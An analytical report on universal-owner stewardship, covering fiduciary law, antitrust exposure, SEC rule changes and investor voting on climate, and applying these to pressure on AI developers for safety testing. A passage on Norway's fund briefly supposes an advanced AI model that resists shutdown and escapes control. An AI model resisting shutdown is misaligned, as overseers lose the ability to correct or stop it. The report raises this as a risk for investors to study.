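Most emitters are out of fund managers' reach. Listed companies account for slightly more than a quarter of US output, and for about 30% of the emissions of the world's 224 major fossil fuel producers. Governments, founders or families also control many listed companies. Tallarita examined the 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a broad global share index. Companies in which an insider owned more than 20% made up 61% of the group's total value, and 94% of its value outside the United States, Canada and Britain. Such insiders usually have much of their wealth in the one company, so they have little reason to sacrifice its profits for other people's portfolios.

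The funds also bear only a fraction of the damage that warming does to society. The companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds, which held $1.4 trillion, earned 8% of their revenue in India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. These regions have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, and are among the most exposed to warming. Tallarita estimates that the funds bear less than half as much of the global damage as they would if their companies' revenue were spread in proportion to world output. Even this estimate overstates the funds' share, because it treats companies as bearing all the local damage, including small farmers' losses and deaths from heat.

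Discounting reduces the incentive much further. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the economy, and cutting emissions now would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100. The fund's share is $10 billion. At 2% a year, a typical rate among climate experts, that share is worth about $2.2 billion in 2023. At 7%, a typical return on shares, it is worth $55 million. If the fund also bore only half of its proportionate share of the damage, it would pay little more than 1% of the socially justified $2.2 billion.

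Condon reached a similar ratio in a March 2025 lecture reviewed by ECGI, a corporate governance research institute. Condon put BlackRock's own exposure to climate losses at about $8.2 billion and the social cost of emissions from its investments at more than $900 billion, so BlackRock would bear less than 1% of that cost. The two calculations measure different things and agree closely partly by luck, but both suggest that even a perfectly loyal manager would ignore most of the harm.

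Share prices may not reflect all of the remaining loss. In an earlier summary, Tallarita cites a survey in which most investment managers thought that the market underestimated future climate losses. If a manager prevents a loss that nobody else expected, share prices will not rise, so its fees will not rise either.

### One manager, many funds

Managers also run narrow funds whose investors would lose from measures that help the market as a whole. Tallarita simulated an emissions cut that took $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and added $1.2 trillion to all other companies. The simulation covered the twenty Big Three index funds with the largest stakes in Exxon.

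State Street's main S&P 500 fund had $11.3 billion in oil companies and $399.6 billion in others. In Tallarita's simulation, it lost $1.9 billion on the oil companies and gained $4.5 billion on the others, for a net gain of $2.6 billion. State Street's energy fund was about one-sixteenth as large, but it held only oil companies and lost $4.2 billion. With all its funds in the simulation combined, State Street's clients lost money even though the market gained $200 billion. BlackRock's and Vanguard's clients gained overall. But most of the funds lost money when Tallarita assumed instead that large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones.

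A manager owes a duty to the investors in each fund and can't trade one group's losses for another's gains. It should therefore vote the energy fund's shares one way and the broad fund's the other, but one stewardship team has usually decided for all the funds. The Big Three have recently split their teams, though not necessarily in a way that separates these two funds. BlackRock, for example, separated its index funds from its actively managed funds, so the same team still covers both the energy index fund and the broad index fund.

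Condon sees an advantage in deciding centrally, because managers can then pursue the largest total gain, and regulators rarely object. By 2020, the SEC had brought only one case over conflicts of interest in fund voting. Tallarita replies that investors in energy funds could leave if their manager openly worked against them.

### Would the clients want this at all?

Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, asks when diversified investors who care only about money would want their managers to force companies to account for the costs they impose on the rest of the portfolio. Practical obstacles may prevent a net gain, and investors have other ways to deal with such costs.

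For example, suppose a manager can make a company spend $100 million on a measure that will save the rest of the portfolio $150 million if the manager has judged the danger correctly, and nothing otherwise. If the manager is right 60% of the time, the measure saves $90 million on average, so clients lose an average of $10 million. To break even, the manager would need to be right two-thirds of the time, even before counting the costs of research and persuasion. A team with 47 minutes per proposal may not be right that often.

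Condon's best reply is that the losses are larger than the standard models suggest. According to ECGI, Condon criticised DICE, the climate model behind the Chevron and Exxon calculation, for leaving out tipping points such as the collapse of ice sheets and for relying on average temperatures when extreme weather does much of the damage. If the true losses were three times as large, BlackRock's clients would gain about $23 billion (3 × $9.7 billion − $6.3 billion) from the emissions cut instead of $3.4 billion. This would leave much more room for error and answer part of Rose's doubt. The manager's reward for acting would also be nearly seven times as large, but still only about 1% to 3% of its clients' gain.

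### How universal owners voted

Brière, Pouget and Ureche-Rangau (2019), in *Do universal owners vote to curb negative corporate externalities*, tested whether broadly diversified managers vote differently from others. They studied how 213 US fund families (a family is all the funds under one manager) voted on 13,108 shareholder resolutions at 2,352 companies from 2013 to 2016. They counted a family as a universal owner if it held more than 2,000 different stocks (roughly the top tenth of families) and traded them slowly. They compared how often families supported resolutions on environmental issues, social issues and executive pay, after allowing for differences in size, age and type of fund.

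Universal owners supported these resolutions less often than similar fund families did. The same was true of narrower groups of resolutions on climate change, human rights and discrimination. The result held when the researchers left out any one universal owner or changed the definition. Families with a larger share of their money in socially responsible funds supported the resolutions more often, which suggests that managers respond more to what their clients ask for than to the breadth of their portfolios.

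The comparison has weaknesses. Families held different companies and therefore voted on different resolutions, which the researchers had not yet adjusted for. Many of the resolutions only asked for a report, so a vote against one doesn't prove indifference to the harm. Brière also works for Amundi, the fund manager that published the paper. Still, if broad ownership strongly affected votes, broad owners should have supported the resolutions more, but the researchers found that they supported them less.

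All the universal owners in this study were managers, or "universal managers" in Quigley's terms. In *Blackrock vs Norway Fund at Shareholder Meetings*, Brière, Pouget and Ureche-Rangau (2020) compared BlackRock, a manager, with Norway's fund, an asset owner. Their votes differed more on greenhouse gas resolutions than on the wider group of resolutions. This time the researchers concluded that universal ownership does appear to give investors some reason to act, as do the moral preferences of the people whose money they invest. With only two investors to compare, they could not easily separate the effect of owning the money from the effect of being Norwegian.

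### Did emissions fall?

Managers might influence companies in private while voting with them in public. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) uses emissions data for 2005 to 2018 and the Big Three's own lists of companies they had met. The managers focused their meetings on large companies with high emissions in which they had large stakes. Among companies in the MSCI share indexes, an increase of one standard deviation in the Big Three's stake was associated with about 2% lower emissions afterwards. The link was stronger in later years, after the managers had publicly committed to act on climate change.

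It is hard to tell whether the managers caused the reduction. Index funds don't pick cleaner companies, so the simplest alternative explanation, that the managers chose companies with lower emissions, doesn't apply to them. But companies in which the Big Three's stake is growing may also be under more pressure from regulators, customers and other investors. And because the managers choose whom to meet, they may meet companies that were already planning to cut emissions.

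Ormazabal and colleagues used the Russell indexes to address this. The Russell 1000 contains the thousand largest US companies, and the Russell 2000 contains the next two thousand. A company that falls just below the cutoff goes from being one of the smallest in the first index to one of the largest in the second, so funds that track the Russell 2000 have to buy a lot of its shares. Small and largely random changes in market value decide which index a company near the cutoff joins. Companies that moved into the Russell 2000 gained Big Three ownership and then emitted less.

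This is the best evidence that the managers had an effect, but companies near the cutoff are far smaller than Exxon, and some of the emissions may have moved to other companies. The managers' motive is also uncertain. Tallarita suggests they may have expected regulation or wanted to please clients who care about the climate, neither of which depends on owning the whole market.

### A small fund defeats Exxon

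A new hedge fund, Engine No. 1, started the best-known successful shareholder campaign on climate change. It was not a universal owner. In December 2020 it began a campaign to replace four of Exxon's directors, though it owned only about 0.02% of the company, worth roughly $40 million. In May 2021, shareholders elected three of its four candidates to the twelve-member board. BlackRock voted for three of the four, and Vanguard and State Street for two each. Several large public pension funds also supported the campaign.

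The campaign reportedly cost about $12.5 million, so it would have had to raise Exxon's share price by 31% for the fund to recover the money through its stake alone. A small investor can accept losing money on a campaign if winning will bring in clients. The Big Three supplied many of the votes at little expense, much as Gordon expects index funds to do when other shareholders start an initiative.

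But Engine No. 1 mainly argued that Exxon was failing its own shareholders. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020 after years of heavy spending on projects with poor returns, and Engine No. 1 said the board had too little energy experience and no credible plan for falling demand. An investor who owned only Exxon shares could have agreed. The vote therefore shows that large managers will remove directors to improve a company, but it is little evidence of whether they would sacrifice that company's profits to protect others. In 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer, a large US shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

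### The coalition and the retreat

Investors formed Climate Action 100+ in December 2017 to share the cost of pressuring companies on climate change. The coalition grew from 225 investors to about 700 by 2023. BlackRock and State Street joined in 2020, but Vanguard never did. ECGI credits the coalition with winning better climate disclosure from companies including Exxon and BP.

In 2023 the coalition announced a second phase, in which members would press companies to carry out plans to cut emissions as well as disclose information. In February 2024 State Street and JPMorgan's fund management arm left, and BlackRock moved its membership to its smaller international business. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independent voting, and BlackRock said they raised legal problems in the United States. Republicans in Congress were already investigating the coalition, and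 a group of Republican-led states later sued the Big Three, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production. Hundreds of other investors stayed. The largest managers had supported requests for information, but they left or reduced their involvement when the coalition began to ask for changes that could cost companies money.

Their votes changed over the same period. BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in the year to June 2021, 7% in the year to June 2023 and 4% a year later, according to InvestmentNews' *Big three US money managers cut ESG support* (2024). In the first half of 2024, State Street supported 6% of environmental proposals and 7% of social ones. Vanguard supported none in 2024 or 2025, and BlackRock's support in 2025 was still in the low single digits, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. For the 2026 season, all three reduced what they expect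 companies to disclose about sustainability, according to Weil's *The Big Three & ESG*.

BlackRock says many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive or had little financial value. This is probably part of the explanation, because in late 2021 the SEC made it harder for companies to keep proposals off the ballot, so weaker ones may have come to a vote. ImpactAlpha's *Investors should be alarmed by the retreat of the Big Three* instead blames pressure from state attorneys general and Congress. Either way, the managers' portfolios were about as exposed to climate damage in 2024 as in 2021. If that exposure had been the main reason for their earlier support, it should not have fallen by nine-tenths.

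### What carries over to AI

The same stewardship teams vote on AI proposals, under the same fees and political pressures. But several of the limits Tallarita describes apply differently to AI. Discounting matters less if the danger is close. A loss five years away counts for 71% of its value at a discount rate of 7% a year and 91% at 2%, but a loss in 2100 counts for forty times as much at 2% as at 7%.

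A manager would also have far fewer companies to watch. Suppose BlackRock hired ten AI specialists at $300,000 each and assigned them to five leading developers. The team would cost $3 million a year and give each developer 500 working days of attention. If BlackRock keeps 1% of any gain, the team must add $300 million a year to BlackRock's clients' holdings to pay for itself. BlackRock manages about $7.4 trillion in index funds that hold shares, so the team would have to lower the chance of a total loss by only 0.004 percentage points. Low fees don't rule out serious work on extreme risks by a manager this large, but they still make it unlikely to do as much as its clients would want.

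It would be harder to tell whether the team had succeeded. Investors can check whether an oil company's emissions fell, and researchers can compare the results across thousands of companies. There is no agreed way to measure the danger from AI, so a manager couldn't easily show its clients what they had gained, and nobody could repeat the emissions study for AI.

Conflicts between funds would probably be worse over AI than over oil. Oil companies made up less than 3% of State Street's S&P 500 fund in Tallarita's simulation, so the fund could absorb a large fall in their value. AI companies, broadly defined, might make up a third of a similar fund today. If a measure cut their value by 17%, about what the oil companies lost in the simulation, such a fund would lose 5.6% of its value before any benefit, compared with 0.5% for oil.

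Managers also run technology funds. Suppose one manager has a $600 billion broad fund with a third of its money in AI companies and a $90 billion fund that holds only AI companies. A safety measure that lowered the value of AI companies by 5% and raised the value of all others by 3% would gain the broad fund $2 billion and lose the AI fund $4.5 billion. Pressing for the measure would protect the savers who own the whole market, but the manager's clients as a group would lose $2.5 billion. The AI fund's investors could also quickly move their money to a rival.

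## Does the law let trustees and directors put the whole portfolio first?

Company directors and pension trustees both have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for the people whose money they look after. Directors owe these duties to their company and its shareholders, while trustees owe them to the members of the pension fund. Rissman, in *When Fiduciaries Collide*, expects these duties to clash more often as pension funds pay more attention to economy-wide risks.

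In the opening example, a trustee whose fund owns both the AI developer and its customers has good reason to ask for the $50 million of tests, but the developer's directors have to consider what the tests would do for the developer.

### The case against Meta's board

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who campaigns for investors' rights, sued in Delaware to require directors to make decisions as diversified owners would. Delaware law governs Meta and most other large US companies. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the case without a trial.

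McRitchie started from the standard wording of Delaware law, under which directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Sensible stockholders diversify, so their returns depend mostly on the whole market, which over time follows the economy. McRitchie concluded that directors must do what is best for the economy as a whole. If that was too big a change to make for every company at once, the court could begin with those large enough to affect the whole economy, such as Meta.

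Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the company but controlled a majority of the votes. In his complaint, McRitchie accused Meta of keeping people on its platforms at the expense of teenagers' mental health and public health, and argued that this raised Meta's profits but harmed the wider economy. Meta's board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021 alone.

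Delaware judges normally defer to business decisions if the directors have no conflict of interest. McRitchie argued that Meta's directors had one because they owned so much Meta stock, and the company's guidelines told outside directors to hold at least $750,000 of it. The directors would then have had to prove that their decisions did not harm the economy.

Meta's lawyers did not deny that the directors put Meta first. They argued that the law required it, and Laster agreed.

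### Why the court refused

Laster relied mainly on decades of Delaware Supreme Court rulings, which a lower court can't overturn. Those rulings are based on the assumption that directors serve the shareholders of their own company. They treat a share as a permanent investment in a company with no planned end, so directors should maximize that company's value over the long term.

Laster said directors can and should still consider harm to others when it affects the company's long-term value, because a company that keeps damaging the economy may become a pariah. An AI developer's board could therefore pay for tests to protect the developer's reputation. But in the earlier example, protecting the developer's own value justified spending at most $2 billion, whereas a diversified owner would have accepted a cost of $150 billion.

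In practice, directors have more freedom than those figures suggest, because judges rarely check such calculations. Gordon argues that directors who followed diversified shareholders' wishes would usually be safe from lawsuits. Delaware law therefore lets a board be cautious if it chooses, but shareholders cannot force it to be.

Laster said McRitchie's strongest argument was that companies harm others, but doubted that changing directors' duties would fix that problem. One reason was that portfolios can gain at the public's expense, for example when rivals with the same owners produce less and charge more. Another was that companies can choose where to incorporate, so if Delaware used its company law to regulate pollution or social media, companies that objected could move to another state.

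Laster thought regulation would work better. Delaware directors may not break the law for profit, even if the fine is smaller than the gain. If a statute required the $50 million of tests and set a $10 million fine for skipping them, the directors could not choose to skip the tests and pay the fine without breaching their duty of loyalty.

### What a company can write into its charter

The ruling leaves companies free to adopt McRitchie's idea in their charters. A charter, a company's founding document, can limit the company's business, restrict its directors' powers or redirect their duties towards diversified investors. Laster drafted sample wording for each option. But in Delaware the board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so outside shareholders can only ask the board to propose one. At Meta, they would also need Zuckerberg's votes.

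A company can also become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. The directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. They could approve the $50 million of tests because of what the customers would save, without having to show that the developer would gain.

Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest, and it protects directors who make an informed, disinterested choice that a reasonable person could accept. Customers and the public can't sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

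The public benefit corporation does not put the portfolio first either. A universal owner might profit if AI lowered wages across the economy, but the corporation's directors would have to weigh the losses of any workers it materially affected.

Rissman knows of only two listed companies that have converted to public benefit corporations, Veeva Systems and United Therapeutics, and none since 2021. In the 2021 voting season, the campaign group the Shareholder Commons filed fifteen proposals asking companies to convert. Most won 2% to 3% of the vote, and the one at Yelp won 12%. Large diversified investors could have used these votes to support letting directors look beyond their own company, but nearly all of them declined.

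### What trustees owe their members

Trustees have a better legal case than directors for considering the whole portfolio. Under US trust law, courts generally judge each investment by its role in the portfolio. In the opening example, trustees who opposed the tests to protect the value of one holding would leave their members $4.5 million worse off on average.

Rissman argues that trustees must monitor economy-wide risks as part of their duty of prudence, and may need to press companies to reduce them. The Meta ruling doesn't prevent this, because it concerns directors' duties. A trustee can lawfully demand the tests, though the company's board is legally free to refuse.

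The opposing argument is that the company's loss is fairly certain, while the portfolio's gain is speculative. The duty of loyalty requires trustees to serve the members, and trustees who accept this tradeoff may be serving a cause instead. Prudence also requires evidence that the danger is large and that the trustees' actions would reduce it.

Walkate and Stewart (2024), in *In the Line of Duty?*, a Columbia University discussion paper, examined both arguments for climate change, using a literature review and about 30 interviews. They concluded that fiduciary duty is "neither a blocker nor an enabler". If investors clearly faced a material risk and could do something about it without losing money, their duty would already allow them to act and might require it. But Walkate and Stewart doubted that investors could do much, because investors lack the budgets and the democratic mandate to change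 whole economies. They thought lobbying for better public policy would achieve more.

Cost also affects what trustees can justify. The trustees of the $15 billion pension fund in the earlier campaign example would struggle to defend paying for a $20 million campaign alone, even if the law let them consider the whole portfolio. Voting for a safety measure or signing a joint letter costs so little that prudence would rarely rule it out.

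### How the United States, Britain and the EU differ

The main US law for private employers' pension plans, ERISA, requires trustees to act solely in members' interests and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial benefits. On that reading, a trustee can consider an AI disaster's effect on members' pensions, but cannot consider the value of members' lives.

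In January 2025, a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting BlackRock's climate goals influence their retirement plan. The judge found that the airline had not breached its duty of prudence, because it had followed normal industry practice. The judge later awarded no damages because the employees had not proved a loss. In May 2025, the Labor Department said it would replace a 2022 rule that let trustees consider climate change and similar factors when they affected risk and return.

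ERISA doesn't cover state pension funds, and the states disagree about whether those funds should consider economy-wide risk. According to Rissman, public funds in Maryland, Vermont and Connecticut have written it into their voting guidelines. By contrast, the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws, proposes a bill for state pension funds that would exclude the risks that diversification can't remove. Under the bill, a risk would not count as material if it comes mainly from events that are "systemic, general, or not investment-specific".

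British trustees have more official encouragement. The Pensions Regulator has described managing systemic risk as core to a trustee's job, and in 2026 Parliament considered amending the Pension Schemes Bill to provide for guidance on climate risk. Nest, the UK's largest pension fund by membership, has said it may vote against the chairs of companies that drop climate commitments without a good explanation. IPE reports that the UK Sustainable Investment and Finance Association, an industry body, wants asset owners to take AI more seriously as a systemic risk too, but the association's advice has no legal force.

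The Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, said in 2014 that trustees may also give some weight to non-financial concerns if they have good reason to think members share them and there is no risk of significant financial harm. On this basis, a trustee could probably consider members' wish to survive, but could not accept a significant financial loss for it.

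EU law requires member states to let workplace pension funds consider the long-term effects of their investments on society and the environment, as long as they invest prudently. Neither Britain nor the EU requires trustees to press AI developers for safety measures.

Trustees can also face lawsuits for giving too little attention to systemic risk. Rissman cites such cases against the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board and the retirement plan of Cushman & Wakefield, a US property company.

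### The coal lawsuit

Trustees and managers who may lawfully act alone can still break antitrust law by acting together. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal output. Two more states had joined by the summer of 2025.

The states relied on two federal laws, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. The Clayton Act forbids buying or using shares to substantially weaken competition, though it exempts purely passive investment. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The states accused the managers of pressing coal companies to mine less and to disclose their future output.

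On 1 August 2025, the judge let most of the case proceed. At this stage judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling did not find that the managers had broken the law. But it treated ordinary stewardship as possible evidence of a conspiracy. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists the conduct treated this way, which included joining climate initiatives, making similar public commitments, meeting company executives and voting alike on disclosure. The judge also counted the managers' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign that they might have agreed to act together.

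The states still have to prove that the managers caused coal output to fall. S&P Global's *Complex market factors glossed over in 11-state suit against coal investors* (2025) reports that wider economic and logistical forces appear to have held production back. Prices can also rise when output falls for reasons unrelated to shareholders.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and accepted restrictions on its US funds' stewardship for five years:

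- It will seek "the best long-term investment returns for investors in each fund".
- It will not ask companies to take particular steps to cut carbon emissions.
- It will not threaten to sell shares to influence a company.
- It will leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, an international investor network, and stay out of groups that advocate specific output or emissions targets.

The first commitment might still let Vanguard consider the whole market on behalf of a fund that owns it. But the last commitment might keep Vanguard from joining an AI safety coalition that called for a limit on computing power.

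BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to throw out claims based on harm to electricity buyers, arguing that these buyers were too far removed from the coal market, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states opposed the request in April.

### When a conversation counts as seeking control

An investor that owns more than 5% of a US listed company must report its stake. Passive investors can file a short form, Schedule 13G. Those who may be trying to influence control of the company must file the longer Schedule 13D, disclose their plans in it and update it promptly. The Big Three own more than 5% of so many companies that filing Schedule 13D for each one would be a heavy burden.

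Under the SEC's February 2025 guidance, a manager with 8% of an AI developer can say that it favours outside safety tests and explain how it usually votes, and still file the short form. It may lose the right to use that form if it threatens to vote against the chair unless the developer agrees to the tests. A pension fund with 1% can make the same threat without filing anything, but if six such funds agree to act together, the law may count them as a single investor with 6%.

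Rissman reports that BlackRock and State Street no longer press US companies forcefully, even for clients who have chosen a more active stewardship service. The SEC also investigated the Big Three's part in the 2021 vote against Exxon's directors, and decided in October 2026 not to bring charges. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* that the agency still signalled a risk to passive managers' use of the short form ahead of the 2027 voting season.

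### Who decides what shareholders vote on

Shareholders may also lose their main way of putting proposals to one another. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, companies must include qualifying shareholder proposals in the voting papers they send out. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back the development of state law. But no US state requires companies to publish the proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

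The SEC also wants to let companies cast a shareholder's votes on proposals left out of the voting papers, unless the shareholder ticks a box to object. If the owners of 70 million of a company's 100 million shares return its voting form, and the owners of a tenth of those 70 million tick the box, management could vote the other 63 million against a proposal that their owners may never have seen.

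The plaintiff in the Meta case is now campaigning against the change. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) reports that the SEC expects companies to save $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. The article also cites research linking successful governance proposals to a 1.3% rise in a company's share price. That gain goes to the company's own shareholders, so it gives little idea of what proposals are worth to a diversified owner trying to prevent harm elsewhere.

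The public comment period closed on 20 November, and the SEC could make a final decision before the 2027 voting season. In *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, Webb and Gambetta (2026) say lawsuits might delay the change, and they report fears that states will compete to offer companies the weakest rules. The current rule has already weakened in practice. Since November 2025, SEC staff have declined to answer most companies' requests to leave proposals out, so more disputes go to court.

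The SEC (2026) has separately proposed to stop accepting the notices that investors file when they urge other shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting votes themselves. Investors could still publish their arguments elsewhere, but these would no longer appear alongside the company's official filings.

Many investors rely on voting advice from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. In July 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC could not regulate this advice as if the firms were soliciting votes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC and other agencies to review how they oversee the firms. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring advisers to disclose when their advice is not based solely on shareholders' financial interests, but a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against the two firms. Glass Lewis has said it will stop offering a single standard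 set of recommendations in 2027. Small pension funds may then have to form their own view on AI safety or choose an adviser's policy that includes one.

### Could asking AI developers to slow down break antitrust law?

Suppose ten large investors agree to vote against directors at every leading AI developer unless all the developers delay their next models by six months. A court might see this as an agreement to restrict output, because customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for existing ones. The investors could also profit from weaker competition between companies they own.

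Good intentions might not protect investors from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition serves the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise. Investors who argued that competition in AI was too dangerous would face the same objection.

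Agreements between developers would probably carry more legal risk than pressure from investors. In a separate case, a federal judge let most claims proceed against shale oil producers accused of conspiring to slow production, according to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*. If investors carried assurances from one AI developer to another, a court could decide that they were helping the developers reach an agreement.

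The investors' best defence would be that they asked for safety and left each developer to decide how much to produce. Courts often accept shared safety standards that improve a product and don't unfairly exclude competitors. Outside testing could make AI more useful to customers, and a developer could sell more of its current model while it tested the next one. Each investor could also show that it decided independently, since acting in the same way is not illegal without an agreement.

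The form of the request therefore matters a great deal. No court has ruled on investors' demands for slower AI development, but the coal ruling and older cases suggest a rough ranking of the forms a request can take.

| What investors do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One fund decides alone to ask a developer for outside tests | Low |
| Several funds agree to ask every developer to publish test results | Moderate, because the coal ruling counted similar votes on disclosure as evidence |
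| Several funds agree to oppose directors unless every developer delays its next model | High |
| Several funds jointly ask Congress to require a delay | Low, because antitrust law generally protects lobbying |

The investors' legal position would be weakest if they asked all the developers to keep to a common slower pace, which might reduce the danger most. In the race between three developers, slowing one achieved only about a quarter of the safety gain from slowing all three. But a court would recognise a common pace as a restraint on output more readily than anything else the investors might ask for.

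## What have large funds asked of AI companies, and how have they voted?

Large investors have been quicker to invest in AI than to decide what to ask of the companies that build it. Majority Action is a US group that campaigns for investors to hold boards to account. Its *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) cites a survey of 800 institutions, together managing more than $17 trillion, in which 96% said they were investing in AI-related opportunities. The group also checked the voting policies of the 25 largest US fund managers and the 25 largest US public pension funds, and found that none explicitly mentioned AI.

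Investors publish voting policies so that companies know when to expect opposition to directors or support for shareholder proposals. A manager whose policy leaves out AI can still oppose a director under the policy's general wording on risk, so the omission doesn't prove that these investors ignore AI. But it gives an AI developer's directors little warning of what would lead these investors to vote against them.

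Majority Action did its count in February 2026, when the Big Three were cutting back their policies. According to Weil, all three also removed references to board diversity for the 2026 season. A new demand on AI would have gone against that trend.

### Whose losses count

Two smaller US pension funds, San Francisco's and Vermont's, added AI to their voting policies in early 2025. They were the first US public pension funds to set out when they might hold directors responsible for AI oversight. Both want boards to disclose how they oversee AI and to keep directors informed about it. San Francisco will generally not base a vote on these matters unless poor oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders", in which case it may oppose the directors responsible. Vermont will review directors case by case after a similar event.

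Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, looks at how a company affects people other than its shareholders. Its policy covers discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy, higher emissions and job losses. Railpen will consider opposing the responsible director if there is evidence of both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance.

In the opening example, a fault in an AI system costs the developer's customers $5 billion, and the developer owes them nothing. San Francisco's and Vermont's policies would probably give them no grounds to oppose the developer's directors, because the developer's own shareholders might lose little. Railpen could oppose a director if it judged the harm to society serious enough and the developer's controls too weak.

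Caroline Escott, Railpen's head of investment stewardship, told Giblin (2025), in *How can investors best oversee AI-related risk?*, that AI is a systemic risk that investors have to manage collectively. Escott gave the example of attackers using AI for more sophisticated cyberattacks, and wants companies to set up controls from the outset because nobody knows what AI will eventually be able to do. In August 2025, Railpen published a framework that investors can use to sort companies by how much they depend on AI, their sector and their place in the AI supply chain. Investors using it expect more of companies with greater exposure and ask companies to report incidents promptly.

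Railpen's voting policy is less precautionary than Escott's argument, because Railpen too waits for evidence of serious harm before opposing a director. Railpen can act earlier by supporting shareholder proposals, and will consider those on board oversight, human rights, misinformation and jobs. Under all three policies, votes against directors might make a developer more careful after a limited accident, but they would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

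### What L&G and Norway's fund expect

L&G, the large British fund manager owned by Legal & General, and Norway's fund both published expectations for AI companies in 2023. L&G wants companies to name a board member or committee accountable for AI risk and to train the board at least once a year. It also wants them to be able to describe what goes into an AI system, how it works and what comes out. L&G expects companies to assess product safety throughout the business cycle, and suggests outside assessments for those exposed to high-risk systems.

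Norway's fund goes further on control, expecting companies to explain how their AI systems "align with human values and intent" and to ensure effective human oversight. It says companies should also consider what would happen if a system failed, and apply extra controls to any system that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society. It adds that independent experts should verify and regularly audit the systems.

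These expectations could cover losing control of an advanced AI. The fund could cite them when asking a developer what it would do if a model resisted shutdown, or who outside the company had checked its safeguards. But the fund doesn't specify a test that a model must pass, or a level of danger at which the developer should stop. A developer could meet most of the expectations with good documents and an annual audit, and the fund would still have to judge whether the controls were strong enough.

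### What investors raise in meetings

Some investors have taken AI up with companies directly. The largest joint effort is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which has pressed the world's biggest technology companies since 2022. The fund managers Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common and Candriam lead it, and most of its members are European managers. Since 2024 it has asked companies to publish four things:

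- ethical principles for developing, buying and using AI;
- an account of who oversees AI within the company;
- the tools and programmes that put the principles into practice;
- assessments of AI's impact, especially on human rights in high-risk uses.

Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), present the coalition as an example to follow and note that it won a PRI award. The award shows that other investors approve of the coalition, but not that AI became safer. The coalition's four requests all concern disclosure, so an outsider can check whether a company has complied. It is harder to tell why a company complied, because the EU's AI Act has also pushed companies to improve how they govern AI. And a company could publish everything the coalition asks for while training a model it couldn't control.

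CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, has mainly asked about jobs. In 2025 it met executives of 18 companies in industries such as retail, restaurants and healthcare to learn how AI was affecting their workers. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, so the meetings gave CalSTRS little chance to influence how developers build it. CalSTRS also spoke to regulators and electricity companies about coal plants that were staying open longer because data centres needed the power. Connecticut's state pension funds are also asking companies about AI and jobs.

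Federated Hermes, a fund manager, concentrates on small and medium-sized software companies. It argues that their products will determine how most people experience AI, and it finds their executives easier to reach. One of its five themes is "AI safety and oversight", particularly where unintended consequences could be severe. This approach is a sensible way to reduce harm from something like a faulty medical tool, but it wouldn't address a danger that arose inside an AI developer's laboratory before any customer had used the model.

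Investors seem more worried than these requests suggest. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams report that 66% of respondents to a poll at the PRI's 20th anniversary event in London thought AI risk had at least as much downside over the next five years as climate risk. People at such an event care more about these subjects than most investors do. The five-year limit also makes AI risk look larger by comparison, because much of the damage from climate change will come later. Respondents may have been thinking of a crash in AI shares or widespread job losses, so the poll doesn't show how many expected a catastrophe.

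Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams found that investors were largely absent from the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, although policymakers there were asking for better evidence on AI risk.

### How shareholders voted

Most shareholder proposals on AI ask a board to publish a report. In the United States these proposals are usually not binding, so a board can ignore even one that passes. Majority Action counted 18 AI proposals that went to a vote in 2025. Excluding the votes of founders and other insiders, eight received more than 20% support and five received more than 30%.

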